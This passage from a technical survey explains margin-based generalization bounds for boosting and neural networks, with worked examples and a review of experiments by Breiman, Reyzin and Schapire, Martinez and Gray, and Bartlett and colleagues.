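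The other theorem in the paper applies to every learning algorithm, not just one that picks the bad vote, which can be built only by someone who knows which inputs the sample missed. For each algorithm there is a source on which, with probability at least 1/100, its vote has an error rate of at least order $\ln|H|/(m\theta^2)$, even though a vote with good training margins exists. In this source, one input has almost all the probability and many others are very rare, each with a label that could equally well be +1 or −1. Suppose there are a million training examples and 40,000 rare inputs, each with a probability of one in ten million. About 90% of the rare inputs are then missing from the sample. An algorithm can only guess their labels and gets about half of them wrong, so the true error is about 0.18%. To cover the case where some margins are small, the proof adds inputs with noisy labels,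 where one label is only slightly more frequent than the other. An algorithm that has seen such an input too few times often picks the wrong label.

The counterexamples rule out any proof that removes the division by $\theta^2$ or the factor $\ln|H|$ for all sources. A bound ten times smaller than the best one known would not contradict them, because they don't settle the constant factors. They also don't formally apply to the worked example, since its margin of 0.2 is above their limit of 1/40.

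### The two bounds of 2025

After 2019 the upper and lower bounds differed only by logarithmic factors. For infinite sets of base classifiers the gap was wider. The best upper bound, by Gao and Zhou, contained the product $\ln(m/d)\ln m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. In February 2025, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, replaced it. When all margins exceed $\theta$, and again leaving out the part that depends on $\delta$, their limit is of order

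$$\frac{d}{\theta^2 m}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\theta^2 m}{d}\right),\qquad \Gamma(x)=\ln x\,\ln^2(\ln x).$$

With 10,000 examples, $d$ = 10, $\theta$ = 0.2 and every constant set to one, the old expression gives 1.59 and the new one 0.16. The corresponding lower bound, which has $\ln x$ in place of $\Gamma(x)$, would give 0.09.

Høgsgaard and Larsen also apply the bound to AdaBoost. If every edge is at least $\gamma$, all training margins eventually reach the order of $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ can replace $\theta$ in the formula. They cite an earlier result that gives a source and a base learning algorithm for which AdaBoost's error is of order $d\ln(\gamma^2m/d)/(\gamma^2m)$. This further weakens the objection about artificial votes, because people use AdaBoost. Some of the worst-case error is due to the algorithm, since a majority vote among three classifiers, each trained by AdaBoost on its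 own sample, has an expected error of order $d/(\gamma^2m)$, without the logarithm.

For finite sets of base classifiers, Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, closed the gap in November 2025. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every vote over $H$ and every threshold $\theta$ above $\sqrt{e\ln|H|/m}$ satisfy

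$$P_D[\,yf(x)\le0\,]\;\le\; s + c\left(\sqrt{s\left(\frac{\ln(e/s)\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2m}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}\right)}+\frac{\ln\!\big(\theta^2m/\ln|H|\big)\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2m}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

Here $s$ is again the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the data or the classifier.

The bound depends mostly on $\theta^2m/\ln|H|$, which works as an effective number of examples. In the worked example it is 400/8.29, so 10,000 examples with margins above 0.2 count for about 48. Halving the margins would reduce this to 12. The reciprocal of this number appears twice in the formula, each time with a logarithm.

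The square root accounts for uncertainty about the small margins and vanishes when $s$ is zero. Its factor $\ln(e/s)$ replaces the older $\ln m$. If a tenth of the margins are small, this factor is 3.3, whereas $\ln m$ is 9.2 with 10,000 examples. The term after the square root remains even when every margin is large. It contains the logarithm of the effective number of examples, 3.9 in the worked example. The unseen inputs in the lower-bound sources are why it can't be dropped. Cutting the permitted probability of failure from 1% to one in a million raises the last term, $\ln(e/\delta)/m$, only from 0.0006 to 0.0015.

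Like Schapire and colleagues in 1998, Larsen and Schalburg replace the vote $f$ with a randomly sampled small vote $g$. Schapire and colleagues made the sampling error negligible on the training set and on new data separately, which took about $\ln m/\theta^2$ draws. Larsen and Schalburg observe that the chance of $g$ misrepresenting $f$ on an example depends only on the margin of $f$ there. The same kind of misrepresentation therefore occurs on the training set and on new data, and most of it cancels when one share is subtracted from the other, so about $\ln(e/s)/\theta^2$ draws are enough. Fewer draws mean fewer small votes to count, which lowers the limit.

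The progress looks like this for the 4,000 stumps with all margins above 0.2:

| Bound | Limit at 10,000 examples, constants set to one | Limit with the proved constants | Examples needed for 0.001, constants set to one | Examples needed for 0.001, proved constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 4.6 billion | 9.8 billion |
| Breiman, 1999 | 0.19 | 8.1 | 3.1 million | 225 million |
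| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | 0.08 | Constant not stated | 1.9 million | Constant not stated |

Larsen and Schalburg's bound, in the last row, almost completely resolves the first complaint. It matches the best known lower bound, a strengthened version from 2020, in its dependence on the margin, the share of small margins, the size of $H$, the number of examples and the probability of failure. The only exception is when the sample is astronomically large relative to $|H|$. But "tight" here means tight up to constant factors, and the bound includes a constant $c$ that is proved to exist but has no stated value. If $c$ were 13, the limit for the stumps would be above 100%. Someone could extract a value by working through the proof, but until then an auditor cannot turn the bound into a percentage.

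### Why the error can be far lower

Even with $c$ equal to one, the bound needs 1.9 million examples to certify an error of at most 0.1%. A developer who tested the finished classifier on about 4,600 fresh labelled examples and found no mistakes could claim the same limit with 99% confidence. The margin bound needs more examples because it has to hold for every vote over $H$ simultaneously, and for every possible source of data, while the test concerns one classifier that is already fixed.

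Ordinary sources are much easier to learn from than the ones in the lower-bound proofs. In those proofs, the label of one rare input gives no information about the label of the next, so an algorithm learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen. In an ordinary source, by contrast, two distorted images of the letter A from the same font usually share most of the features that a decision tree uses, so a tree that classifies the first correctly will probably classify the second correctly too. This regularity lowers the true error, but a formula that uses only $\theta$, $s$, $m$ and $|H|$ can't account for it, because none of these quantities measures it.

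A margin bound that uses more information can be tighter. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) derives a refined bound that can be much smaller than the earlier ones for a very natural kind of voting classifier, even though all of that classifier's training margins equal $\theta$. This is compatible with the lower bounds, which apply only to formulas built from the usual quantities.

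*Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues, 2021) studies votes whose weights are drawn at random from a learned distribution. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of such a randomised classifier, and the limit rises with the distance between the learned distribution and one chosen beforehand. For a particular family of distributions, the expected error has an exact formula, so the algorithm can minimise the bound directly during training. In the paper's experiments, the resulting bounds were non-vacuous and tight, and the accuracy was state of the art among methods that minimise bounds of this type. However, the guarantee covers a randomised vote trained to minimise the bound, and a developer could not get it by measuring the margins of an existing AdaBoost classifier.

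### What a loose bound can still explain

Breiman remarked that margin bounds exceed one in practical cases, and his own does so in the worked example. Schapire and colleagues had conceded that their bounds were "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions", but they argued that the bounds explain the shape of the learning curves qualitatively and could help to design better voting methods. On this view, a loose bound can still identify the right variables, here the margins rather than the number of rounds.

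The lower bounds give this defence more support than it had in 1998. Upper and lower bounds now agree on how the worst-case error depends on $\theta$, so the division by $\theta^2$ cannot be an accident of one proof. For some sources of data, halving the margins means that the same guarantee requires about four times as many examples. Grønlund and colleagues add that matching bounds matter in practice, because an algorithm designed to minimise a bound that isn't tight may be minimising the wrong quantity.

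The defence is weaker for ordinary data. Belanich and Ortiz (2015), in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, call the looseness of the margin bound its most striking problem, because the bound does not explain how the test error behaves. The bound allows the error to swing wildly beneath it or climb until it reaches it, but on the data sets they examined, the error settled at a stable value. When they boosted stumps on heart-disease data for 20,000 rounds, the classifier appeared to overfit for the first 5,000 rounds and then its test error levelled off. They prove that the error settles for the version of AdaBoost that always picks the best available base classifier, mainly on the condition that no two candidates tie for best. Their proof treats the changing example weights as a dynamical system and does not use the size of the margins. It explains why the error settles but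 does not limit the value it settles at.

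## When a larger margin goes with a worse test error

In 1999, Breiman tested whether larger margins lower a voting classifier's error by deliberately raising them with arc-gv, and its test errors were usually higher than AdaBoost's. Researchers have argued over his result for two decades and have identified several things that a comparison of margins must hold fixed.

### How arc-gv raises the minimum margin

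Arc-gv trains base classifiers and reweights the examples exactly as AdaBoost does. Only the size of each vote differs. As Reyzin and Schapire set it out, a base classifier with weighted error $\varepsilon_t$ receives

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t} - \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the minimum margin of the vote built so far, taken as zero in the first round. The first term is AdaBoost's vote, 0.42 for a weighted error of 0.3. If the minimum margin so far is 0.1, arc-gv lowers this to 0.32, and if the minimum margin is 0.4, to zero. While the vote still gets some training example wrong, $\rho_t$ is negative and arc-gv's vote is larger than AdaBoost's.

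Arc-gv's voting weight for a new base classifier reaches zero at a minimum margin of exactly 0.4 because no vote can exceed that margin if the best available base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3. A base classifier scores +1 on the examples it gets right and −1 on the others, so the best one has a weighted average margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The weighted average margin of any vote is a mixture of its base classifiers' averages, so it cannot exceed 0.4, and the vote's minimum margin cannot exceed that average. Once the minimum margin reaches 0.4, arc-gv adds nothing to the vote, whereas AdaBoost would still add the new classifier with a weight of 0.42.

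Breiman arrived at arc-gv by treating prediction as a game in which one player picks training examples and the other picks a weighted combination of base classifiers. He proved that the algorithm converges to the optimal strategy, the combination with the largest possible minimum margin. Reyzin and Schapire add that the edges must be large enough, which holds if every round uses the base classifier with the largest edge.

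### Five data sets, five higher errors

Breiman used a standard program, CART, to grow decision trees as base classifiers, and pruned them to a fixed number of leaves so that neither AdaBoost nor arc-gv could gain by growing bigger trees. He ran both algorithms for 100 rounds. The results were clearest with 16 leaves, where arc-gv's margins were higher across the whole distribution. His own bound, which depends on the minimum margin, was lower for arc-gv, but AdaBoost usually had the lower test error. He concluded that the explanation by margins "is not complete".

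Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 16-leaf trees on five data sets, two of which contain handwritten digits (1 against 7 and 4 against 9). They saw clearly higher margins for arc-gv only when they ran 500 rounds, so they report those results, averaged over ten random splits into training and test data. The table lists AdaBoost's value first and arc-gv's second.

| Data set | Test examples | Minimum margin | Test error | Average tree depth |
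|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 69 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46% / 3.04% | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 36 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46% / 7.69% | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 5,000 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 5,000 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 2,175 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18% / 3.45% | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the higher test error in every row, but the evidence is stronger for the digits than for the cancer or ionosphere data. On the cancer data, the difference is about four mistakes in 690 predictions over the ten splits. On the ionosphere data, it is about 15 in 360, and the ten splits are not independent trials because they all reuse the same 351 examples. On the digits, with 5,000 test examples, the errors for 1 against 7 correspond to 48 mistakes per split for AdaBoost and 88 for arc-gv.

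### Were arc-gv's trees more complex?

Reyzin and Schapire point to the last column, which shows that arc-gv's trees were deeper. The 1998 theorem depends on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins, and Breiman had controlled only the number of leaves. Deeper trees apply more tests before some predictions, so some of their leaves cover very specific groups of examples and are more likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. On the cancer data, the average depth of AdaBoost's trees fell and settled over the rounds, while that of arc-gv's trees rose for about 200 rounds before levelling off.

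They also measured overfitting directly, as the difference between a single tree's test error and its unweighted training error. The difference was 4.1 percentage points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost on the cancer data, and 9.9 and 8.9 on the ionosphere data. It was larger for arc-gv's trees on all five data sets. So the two algorithms differed in more than their margins, and arc-gv's higher test error no longer contradicts the theory qualitatively.

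A rough count for the digits suggests that depth cannot account for the result quantitatively if complexity is measured, as Reyzin and Schapire measure it, by the number of possible trees. There are about 9.7 million ways to arrange 16 leaves in a binary tree, which contributes at most 16 to $\ln|H|$. The images have 196 pixels with four intensity levels each, so each of a tree's 15 splits can be any of 588 tests, and choosing them contributes 96. Labelling the leaves adds another 11. Even if AdaBoost were confined to the single shallowest arrangement while arc-gv used all of them, $\ln|H|$ would be only 15% larger for arc-gv. The complexity term divides $\ln|H|$ by the square of the margin, and on both pairs of digits arc-gv's larger minimum margin is enough to offset an increase of about 17%. The formula would therefore still give arc-gv the smaller upper limit on test error, so the reply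 has to rest on the measured overfitting of the trees instead of the count.

That evidence is weakest for 1 against 7, where Breiman's result is strongest. The tree depths were almost the same, 7.41 and 7.47, and the overfitting per tree differed by only 0.1 points, yet arc-gv's error was nearly double AdaBoost's. The errors of the individual trees suggest another cause. Arc-gv's trees had an average test error of 2.6%, compared with 5.6% for AdaBoost's. Voting cut AdaBoost's error to about a sixth of its average tree's error, but cut arc-gv's only to about two thirds. A vote can cancel mistakes only if different trees make them on different inputs, so arc-gv's trees probably shared more of their mistakes. Reyzin and Schapire call the low individual errors curious and say that better trees don't necessarily produce a better vote.

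### The same test with stumps

Decision stumps allow a fairer comparison, since all stumps are about equally complex. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials. The overfitting per stump now differed between the algorithms by at most 0.1 points on any data set. AdaBoost's value is again listed first.

| Data set | Minimum margin | Average margin | Test error |
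|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −0.06 / −0.01 | 0.27 / 0.07 | 4.29% / 4.15% |
| Ionosphere | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.09 | 9.58% / 10.27% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 1.10% / 1.12% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | −0.07 / −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 6.28% / 6.38% |
| Splice | −0.07 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.06 | 6.79% / 7.22% |

When arc-gv could not use deeper trees, it raised its minimum margin by lowering all the others. It had the larger minimum on three data sets, but AdaBoost's average margins were two to four times as high on all five. AdaBoost also had the lower error on four of the five. This fits the view that error depends on the whole distribution of margins rather than on the minimum alone.

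Average margin is only loosely related to test error, though. On the cancer data, AdaBoost's average margin was nearly four times arc-gv's, yet its error was slightly higher. In telling 1 from 7, AdaBoost averaged 0.36 to arc-gv's 0.14 but made only one fewer mistake in 5,000. The experiment also could not settle the original question of whether a vote with higher margins throughout has a lower error when the base classifiers are equally complex. Arc-gv never produced such a vote in this experiment. Reyzin and Schapire tried other base classifiers of constant complexity, found AdaBoost's average margins higher each time, and left the question open.

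### A point inside the distribution

If the minimum is the wrong summary of a margin distribution, theory should supply a better one. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, let the bound itself choose. Pick a share $q$ of the training examples to write off as having small margins, and let $\hat\theta(q)$ be the largest threshold such that no more than that share lies at or below it. A larger $q$ adds to the error that the bound must allow for, but it also raises the threshold, and a higher threshold makes the complexity term smaller. For a finite set of base classifiers, the true error is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than

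$$\frac{\ln|H|}{m} + \min_q D^{-1}\!\big(q,\,u(\hat\theta(q))\big),$$

$$u(\theta)=\frac1m\left(\frac{8}{\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{2m^2}{\ln|H|}\,\ln(2|H|)+2\ln|H|+\ln\frac m\delta\right).$$

The function $D^{-1}(q,u)$ is the largest plausible true probability of an event that occurs in a share $q$ of the sample, where $u$ measures how unlucky a sample the bound must allow for. The best $q$ is called the equilibrium margin error, and the corresponding threshold is the equilibrium margin.

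In the earlier example, with 4,000 stumps, 10,000 training examples, a minimum margin of 0.2 and a 1% probability of failure, the limit is 95% if no examples are written off. If only a fifth of the examples have margins of 0.5 or less, writing off those 2,000 examples lowers the limit to 68%. Both limits are too high to be useful to anyone who has to approve a classifier. Wang and colleagues prove that their bound is never worse than Breiman's. They also prove that, of two votes, the one with the larger equilibrium margin and the smaller equilibrium margin error has the lower limit. This rule does not apply when the vote with the larger equilibrium margin also has the larger equilibrium margin error.

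Gao and Zhou apply the same idea by sorting the margins and using the $k$-th smallest. Breiman's bound corresponds to $k$ = 1, and choosing the best $k$ gives essentially the equilibrium margin bound. In the example, ignoring a fifth of the sample means using the 2,001st smallest margin. For any fixed $k$, the bound shrinks with the sample size at the same rate as it does for the minimum margin, so using the second or third smallest changes little in a large sample. The gain comes from increasing $k$ in proportion to the sample size.

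Gao and Zhou prove a bound on the whole margin distribution that is sharper than Breiman's. This removes his argument that the sharpest theory available pointed to the minimum margin. They regard their results as a complete answer to Breiman, but they don't explain his experiment with trees. In that experiment, arc-gv's margins were higher across the whole distribution, so any bound that uses only margins, sample size and a common set of 16-leaf trees still gives arc-gv the better guarantee.

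Wang and colleagues tested the equilibrium margin using LP-AdaBoost, a method Grove and Schuurmans devised in 1998. It keeps the base classifiers that AdaBoost has already found and uses linear programming to choose the weights that maximise the minimum margin. AdaBoost and LP-AdaBoost therefore combine the same trees, which avoids the dispute about tree depth. Wang and colleagues compared the two after 100 rounds on 17 data sets, once with stumps and once with eight-leaf trees of fixed shape, averaging over 50 runs.

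The minimum margin was again a poor guide to test error. On the Magic04 data set, with trees, LP-AdaBoost raised it from −0.21 to −0.09, but the test error rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. The equilibrium margin was a better guide in this case. It was smaller for LP-AdaBoost and its margin error was larger, both consistent with the higher test error. By the paper's criteria, 24 of the 34 comparisons agree with the theory, including some in which the two votes did not differ significantly. The theory holds for 11 of the 12 larger data sets with stumps, but for only one of the five small data sets with trees. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the bound being loose with only a few hundred examples and to the crude way it counts complex trees. The bound was above 50% for most of the data sets.

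### Raising every margin at once

If one vote had larger margins than another on every example, it would not matter which summary of the margins we compared. Wang and colleagues proposed using linear programming to look for such votes, but reported that they usually could not improve on AdaBoost's weights. In *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance of Ensemble Methods*, Martinez and Gray (2019) did find improvements by combining more trees, up to 1,000 in their main comparisons. When a vote has many more trees than training examples, and the trees are varied enough, some change to the weights will usually raise every margin.

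Their program keeps AdaBoost's trees and replaces the weights $\alpha_t$ with new ones $\alpha'_t$. If $m_i$ is the old margin of example $i$, it solves

$$\max\ \xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\sum_t\alpha'_t h_t(x_i)\ \ge\ m_i+\xi\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\xi$ and the new weights may not be negative and the weights sum to one. Every margin then rises by at least $\xi$. When $\xi$ is zero, no margin falls. The minimum, the average and every percentile can only improve, so nobody can object that the experiment optimised the wrong one, and since the trees are the same, nobody can object that they were deeper.

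On the ionosphere data, with 750 four-leaf trees, all margins rose by at least 0.033 and the test error fell from 6.60% to 5.66%, or one fewer mistake on about 106 test examples. On Australian Credit, a data set of credit card applications, with 500 16-leaf trees, all margins rose by at least 0.030, but the test error rose from 11.06% to 14.42%. The equilibrium margin also rose, from 0.24 to 0.28, and its margin error fell from 0.52 to 0.41, so the rule of Wang and colleagues gives the new vote the smaller error bound.

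The increase on Australian Credit is about seven more errors on about 208 test examples. How strong this evidence is depends on how many examples the two votes labelled differently. If they differed on exactly seven and AdaBoost was right each time, that result would happen by chance one time in 128. If they differed on 21 and AdaBoost was right on 14, a split at least that favourable to AdaBoost would happen by chance about one time in ten.

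Martinez and Gray then compared the two votes on 20 data sets, with stumps and with four-leaf trees of depth 2. Most results were ties, many of them in cases where the margins hardly changed. With stumps, the program never raised all margins by more than 0.0023, so those 80 comparisons provide very little evidence about large margins. The trees allowed larger increases. With 1,000 trees, Martinez and Gray count six wins for the reweighted vote, one loss and 13 ties, but the individual results show a second loss, on a data set whose margins stayed practically the same. The wins are also small, amounting to one or two test examples on four of the six data sets.

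The comparisons with four-leaf trees in which every margin rose by at least 0.01 are more informative. There are 26 of them across all the vote sizes tested, and the reweighted vote won nine, lost seven and tied ten. They are not independent, because several use the same data set with different numbers of trees, but they show no clear tendency in either direction. They support neither Martinez and Gray's remark that the reweighted vote most often does worse nor the idea that larger margins reliably help.

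The paper's best counterexample is TwoNorm, though Australian Credit is more conspicuous. TwoNorm is a synthetic data set with 300 training and 3,000 test examples. At each of the four vote sizes, every margin rose, but the reweighted vote made between 18 and 28 more mistakes than AdaBoost. With 1,000 trees, AdaBoost made 177 mistakes and the reweighted vote made 198. Martinez and Gray also went up to 10,000 trees on ThreeNorm, a similar data set, and the test error got worse as the margins kept improving.

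Martinez and Gray conclude that the theory of large margins, as usually stated, is insufficient, though they say explicitly that they are not trying to prove it wrong. The TwoNorm results support this limited conclusion, because they show that raising all margins with the same trees and the same training data does not guarantee a lower error. Martinez and Gray describe the contrary belief as an overinterpretation of the 1998 bound.

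Larger margins do sometimes go with lower errors, on the ionosphere data and elsewhere. Using stumps on a data set called Image, Wang and colleagues found that LP-AdaBoost raised the equilibrium margin from 0.46 to 0.75, lowered its margin error, and reduced the test error from 3.2% to 2.9%. Martinez and Gray also recount two earlier successes. An algorithm called DOOM, which optimises an average cost computed from all the margins, beat AdaBoost in most of the examples its designers tried. MD-Boost, which raises the average margin while reducing the variance, beat AdaBoost on many standard data sets. Neither is a pure test of large margins, because MD-Boost's margins were not higher throughout the distribution, and the size of the minimum margin was not critical in the work on DOOM.

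### Trees that hardly vote

In all these experiments, each base classifier outputs +1 or −1. Gradient boosting, which produces many of the most accurate voting classifiers in use, also adds trees one at a time, but each tree outputs a real number, which can be close to zero on inputs where the tree has little to correct. To calculate margins for such a vote, researchers scale each tree so that its largest absolute output is 1, adjust its weight to compensate, and then normalize the weights to sum to 1.

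*Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* compares AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, on a data set of forest cover types, using trees of the same size for both. AdaBoost's margins were much larger, not only at the minimum but at every rank where at least one of the two votes had a non-negative margin. LightGBM still had a slightly lower test error. Reyzin and Schapire's reply does not explain this result, because LightGBM's trees were deeper, which on their account should have made its error higher.

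A larger margin can go with a worse test error because margins shrink when later trees output 0. Suppose the first tree outputs 1 on an example whose correct label is +1, and 99 more trees with equal weight all output 0. The prediction stays the same and no tree's output contradicts it, but the margin drops from 1 to 0.01, and the factor $1/\theta^2$ in the usual bounds grows from 1 to 10,000. LightGBM's trees come close to this pattern. Only about one in 5,000 of their outputs had an absolute value above 0.95, and the margins fell quickly during training.

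To remedy this, the paper replaces $1/\theta^2$ with the larger of $V/\theta^2$ and $1/\theta$. $V$ is the squared difference between a single tree's output and the output of the whole vote, averaged over the trees and the training examples with extra weight on the worst examples. When trees output only +1 or −1 and the margins are small, $V$ is close to 1, so the new factor is about as large as $1/\theta^2$. Suppose instead that 100 equally weighted trees vote and, on every training example, one tree outputs the correct label and the rest output 0. All margins are then 0.01, but $V$ is below 0.01, so the factor is 100 instead of 10,000.

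This improvement fits the proof of the 1998 theorem, which replaces the vote with a small random sample of its base classifiers. If almost every draw outputs 0, the average of the draws fluctuates less than if each is +1 or −1, so a smaller sample represents the vote equally well. On the forest data, the new factor puts LightGBM slightly ahead of AdaBoost, in line with the test errors. The refinement came after the observation it explains, so this agreement is weak evidence. The paper also reports other data sets on which LightGBM's average margins were much worse than AdaBoost's.

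### What "all else equal" has to include

Reyzin and Schapire summarise the margins explanation as the claim that higher margins result in lower error when all other factors are equal. Two of these factors, the number of training examples and the set of possible base classifiers, are in the original formula. Arc-gv's trees show that it is not enough for two algorithms to choose from the same set, because one may favour trees that overfit more. The chosen trees also need to be similar in depth and in how far their training errors understate their test errors.

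The base classifiers' outputs must also be on the same scale, or a vote whose trees mostly abstain will look less decisive than it is. "Higher margins" must refer to the whole distribution, because a single summary can hide errors. An average margin of 0.3 can mean that every example has a margin of 0.3, or that half have 0.8 and the other half, all misclassified, have −0.2. Gao and Zhou give an example of three votes with the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

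TwoNorm satisfies all of these conditions, and the error still rose. The remaining factor is how often the base classifiers make mistakes on the same new inputs. Suppose three equally weighted trees classify every training example correctly, so that all training margins are 1, and each tree mislabels 10% of new inputs. With these same margins, the vote is always right if no two trees err on the same input, but wrong 10% of the time if all three err on the same inputs.

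Reweighting the trees can change how much their mistakes overlap, because it changes which trees count. The linear program gave positive weight to only 90 of 750 trees in the ionosphere experiment and 94 of 500 in the Australian Credit experiment. Concentrating the vote may have reduced the benefit of averaging, although Martinez and Gray did not test that explanation. An auditor with the model and its training data can check the trees' depth, the scale of their outputs and every margin, but needs labelled examples not used in training to measure how much the trees' mistakes overlap on new inputs.

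## Margins in neural networks

Unlike a voting margin, a neural network's output margin has no fixed scale, so it means little until we divide it by a measure of the size of the network's weights. Researchers have used margins normalised in this way to prove limits on a network's error, and have also used margins to predict which of many networks will do well on test data. The predictions have worked much better than the limits, but they depend on how the networks are trained.

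### Why the margin needs a divisor

In a ReLU network with five layers of weights and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies every output margin by 32 but changes no prediction.

A bound that used the raw margin would therefore be false. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, writes out what its complexity term would look like, leaving out logarithms:

$$\frac{B D\sqrt{H}}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}.$$

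Here $B$ limits the length of the inputs, $D$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of units per layer, $\gamma$ is a margin that the training examples exceed, and $m$ is the number of training examples. Suppose a two-label network has memorised randomly labelled images, so its true error is 50%. Scaling up its weights until $\gamma$ is a million times as large would push this "limit" on the error close to zero.

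Ordinary training also inflates the margins. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so the weights keep growing. Bartlett and colleagues observed this growth in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The raw margins at the end of training looked similar whether the labels were true or random, although a network that has learned random labels can't do better than chance on new images.

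### The bound of 2017

Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound in which the divisor comes out of the mathematics. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ independent training examples, every network and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2\,R}{\gamma\,n}\,\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$R=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

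The term $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less. $R$ is the spectral complexity of a network with $L$ weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$. The tilde means that the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The spectral norm $\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The number $\rho_i$ bounds how much the fixed function that follows the matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs, and it is 1 for ReLU units. The product of these factors over all layers limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Some guarantees for single inputs are based on the same limit.

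The bracket on the right corrects for how many directions each layer uses. Its numerator subtracts a reference matrix $M_i$, chosen before training, from the layer's weight matrix, then adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in the result. For example, a matrix that passes on only one of its 1,000 inputs has a spectral norm of 1, as does the identity matrix, which passes on all of them. With a reference matrix of zero, the numerator is 1 for the first matrix and 1,000 for the identity. A reference matrix of zero suits AlexNet, but for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their own input, Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity, so that only departures from it add to the complexity.

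$\lVert X\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all training inputs. If every input has length $B$, it equals $B\sqrt n$, so the main term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. $W$ is the largest number of values in any layer, counting the input. If the reference matrices are zero, doubling one layer's weights doubles both $R$ and the margins, so the ratio $R/\gamma$ stays the same.

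The proof has to count networks, just as the 1998 proof for votes counted small votes. Bartlett and colleagues approximate each layer's output on the training inputs by a member of a finite set. They limit the size of the set with a lemma by Maurey, which approximates an object by an average of a few simple ones, much as a small vote approximates a large one. An approximation error in an early layer can grow in later layers by at most the product of their spectral norms, so the bound includes that product. With a larger margin, the approximation can be coarser, so there are fewer networks to count.

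For an example of its size, take a network with 1,000 input values, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, in which every unit's incoming weights have length 1. Random weights of that length give each hidden layer a spectral norm of about 2. Let the output layer's be 1. The product is then 4, the correction is $(500^{2/3}+500^{2/3}+10^{2/3})^{3/2}$, or about 1,490, and $R$ is about 5,970. Suppose all 50,000 training images have length 1 and margins above 1. With the hidden constants and logarithms set to one, the main term is

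$$\frac{5{,}970}{\sqrt{50{,}000}}\times\ln 1{,}000\approx 184.$$

The resulting limit on the error is 18,400%. Bringing the limit below 100% would take 1.7 billion images, and bringing it down to 1% would take 17 trillion. A third hidden layer of the same kind would make the limit 3.6 times as large, even if the layer improved the classifier.

The normalised margins are still informative. When Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by $R\lVert X\rVert_2/n$, AlexNet's margins on CIFAR-10 were clearly larger with true labels than with random labels. Margins were larger still on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many methods classify with about 1% error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. The distributions of normalised margins also settled during training while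 the weights kept growing.

### Predicting the gap

Ordering tasks by difficulty is a form of prediction, and a statistic can predict well without supporting a useful guarantee. Suppose 100 networks have identical margins, but 99 have a generalisation gap of 5 points and one has a gap of 60. Predicting 5 points for every network would be right 99 times, but a guarantee based on those margins alone would have to allow for a gap of 60.

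In 2018, Jiang and colleagues tried to predict the gap from the normalised boundary distances introduced earlier. They measured these distances for every correctly classified training example, at the input and at three hidden layers. They summarised each layer's distances by the median, the two quartiles and two values marking the ends of the ordinary range, giving 20 numbers per network. They then used a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers to predict the gap.

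They trained three sets of networks, varying factors such as width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (training on shifted or flipped copies of the images). They measured fit with the coefficient of determination $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average gap.

| Networks | Number | Range of gaps | Adjusted $R^2$ | $R^2$ on held-out networks |
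|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 points | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 points | 0.97 | 0.96 |

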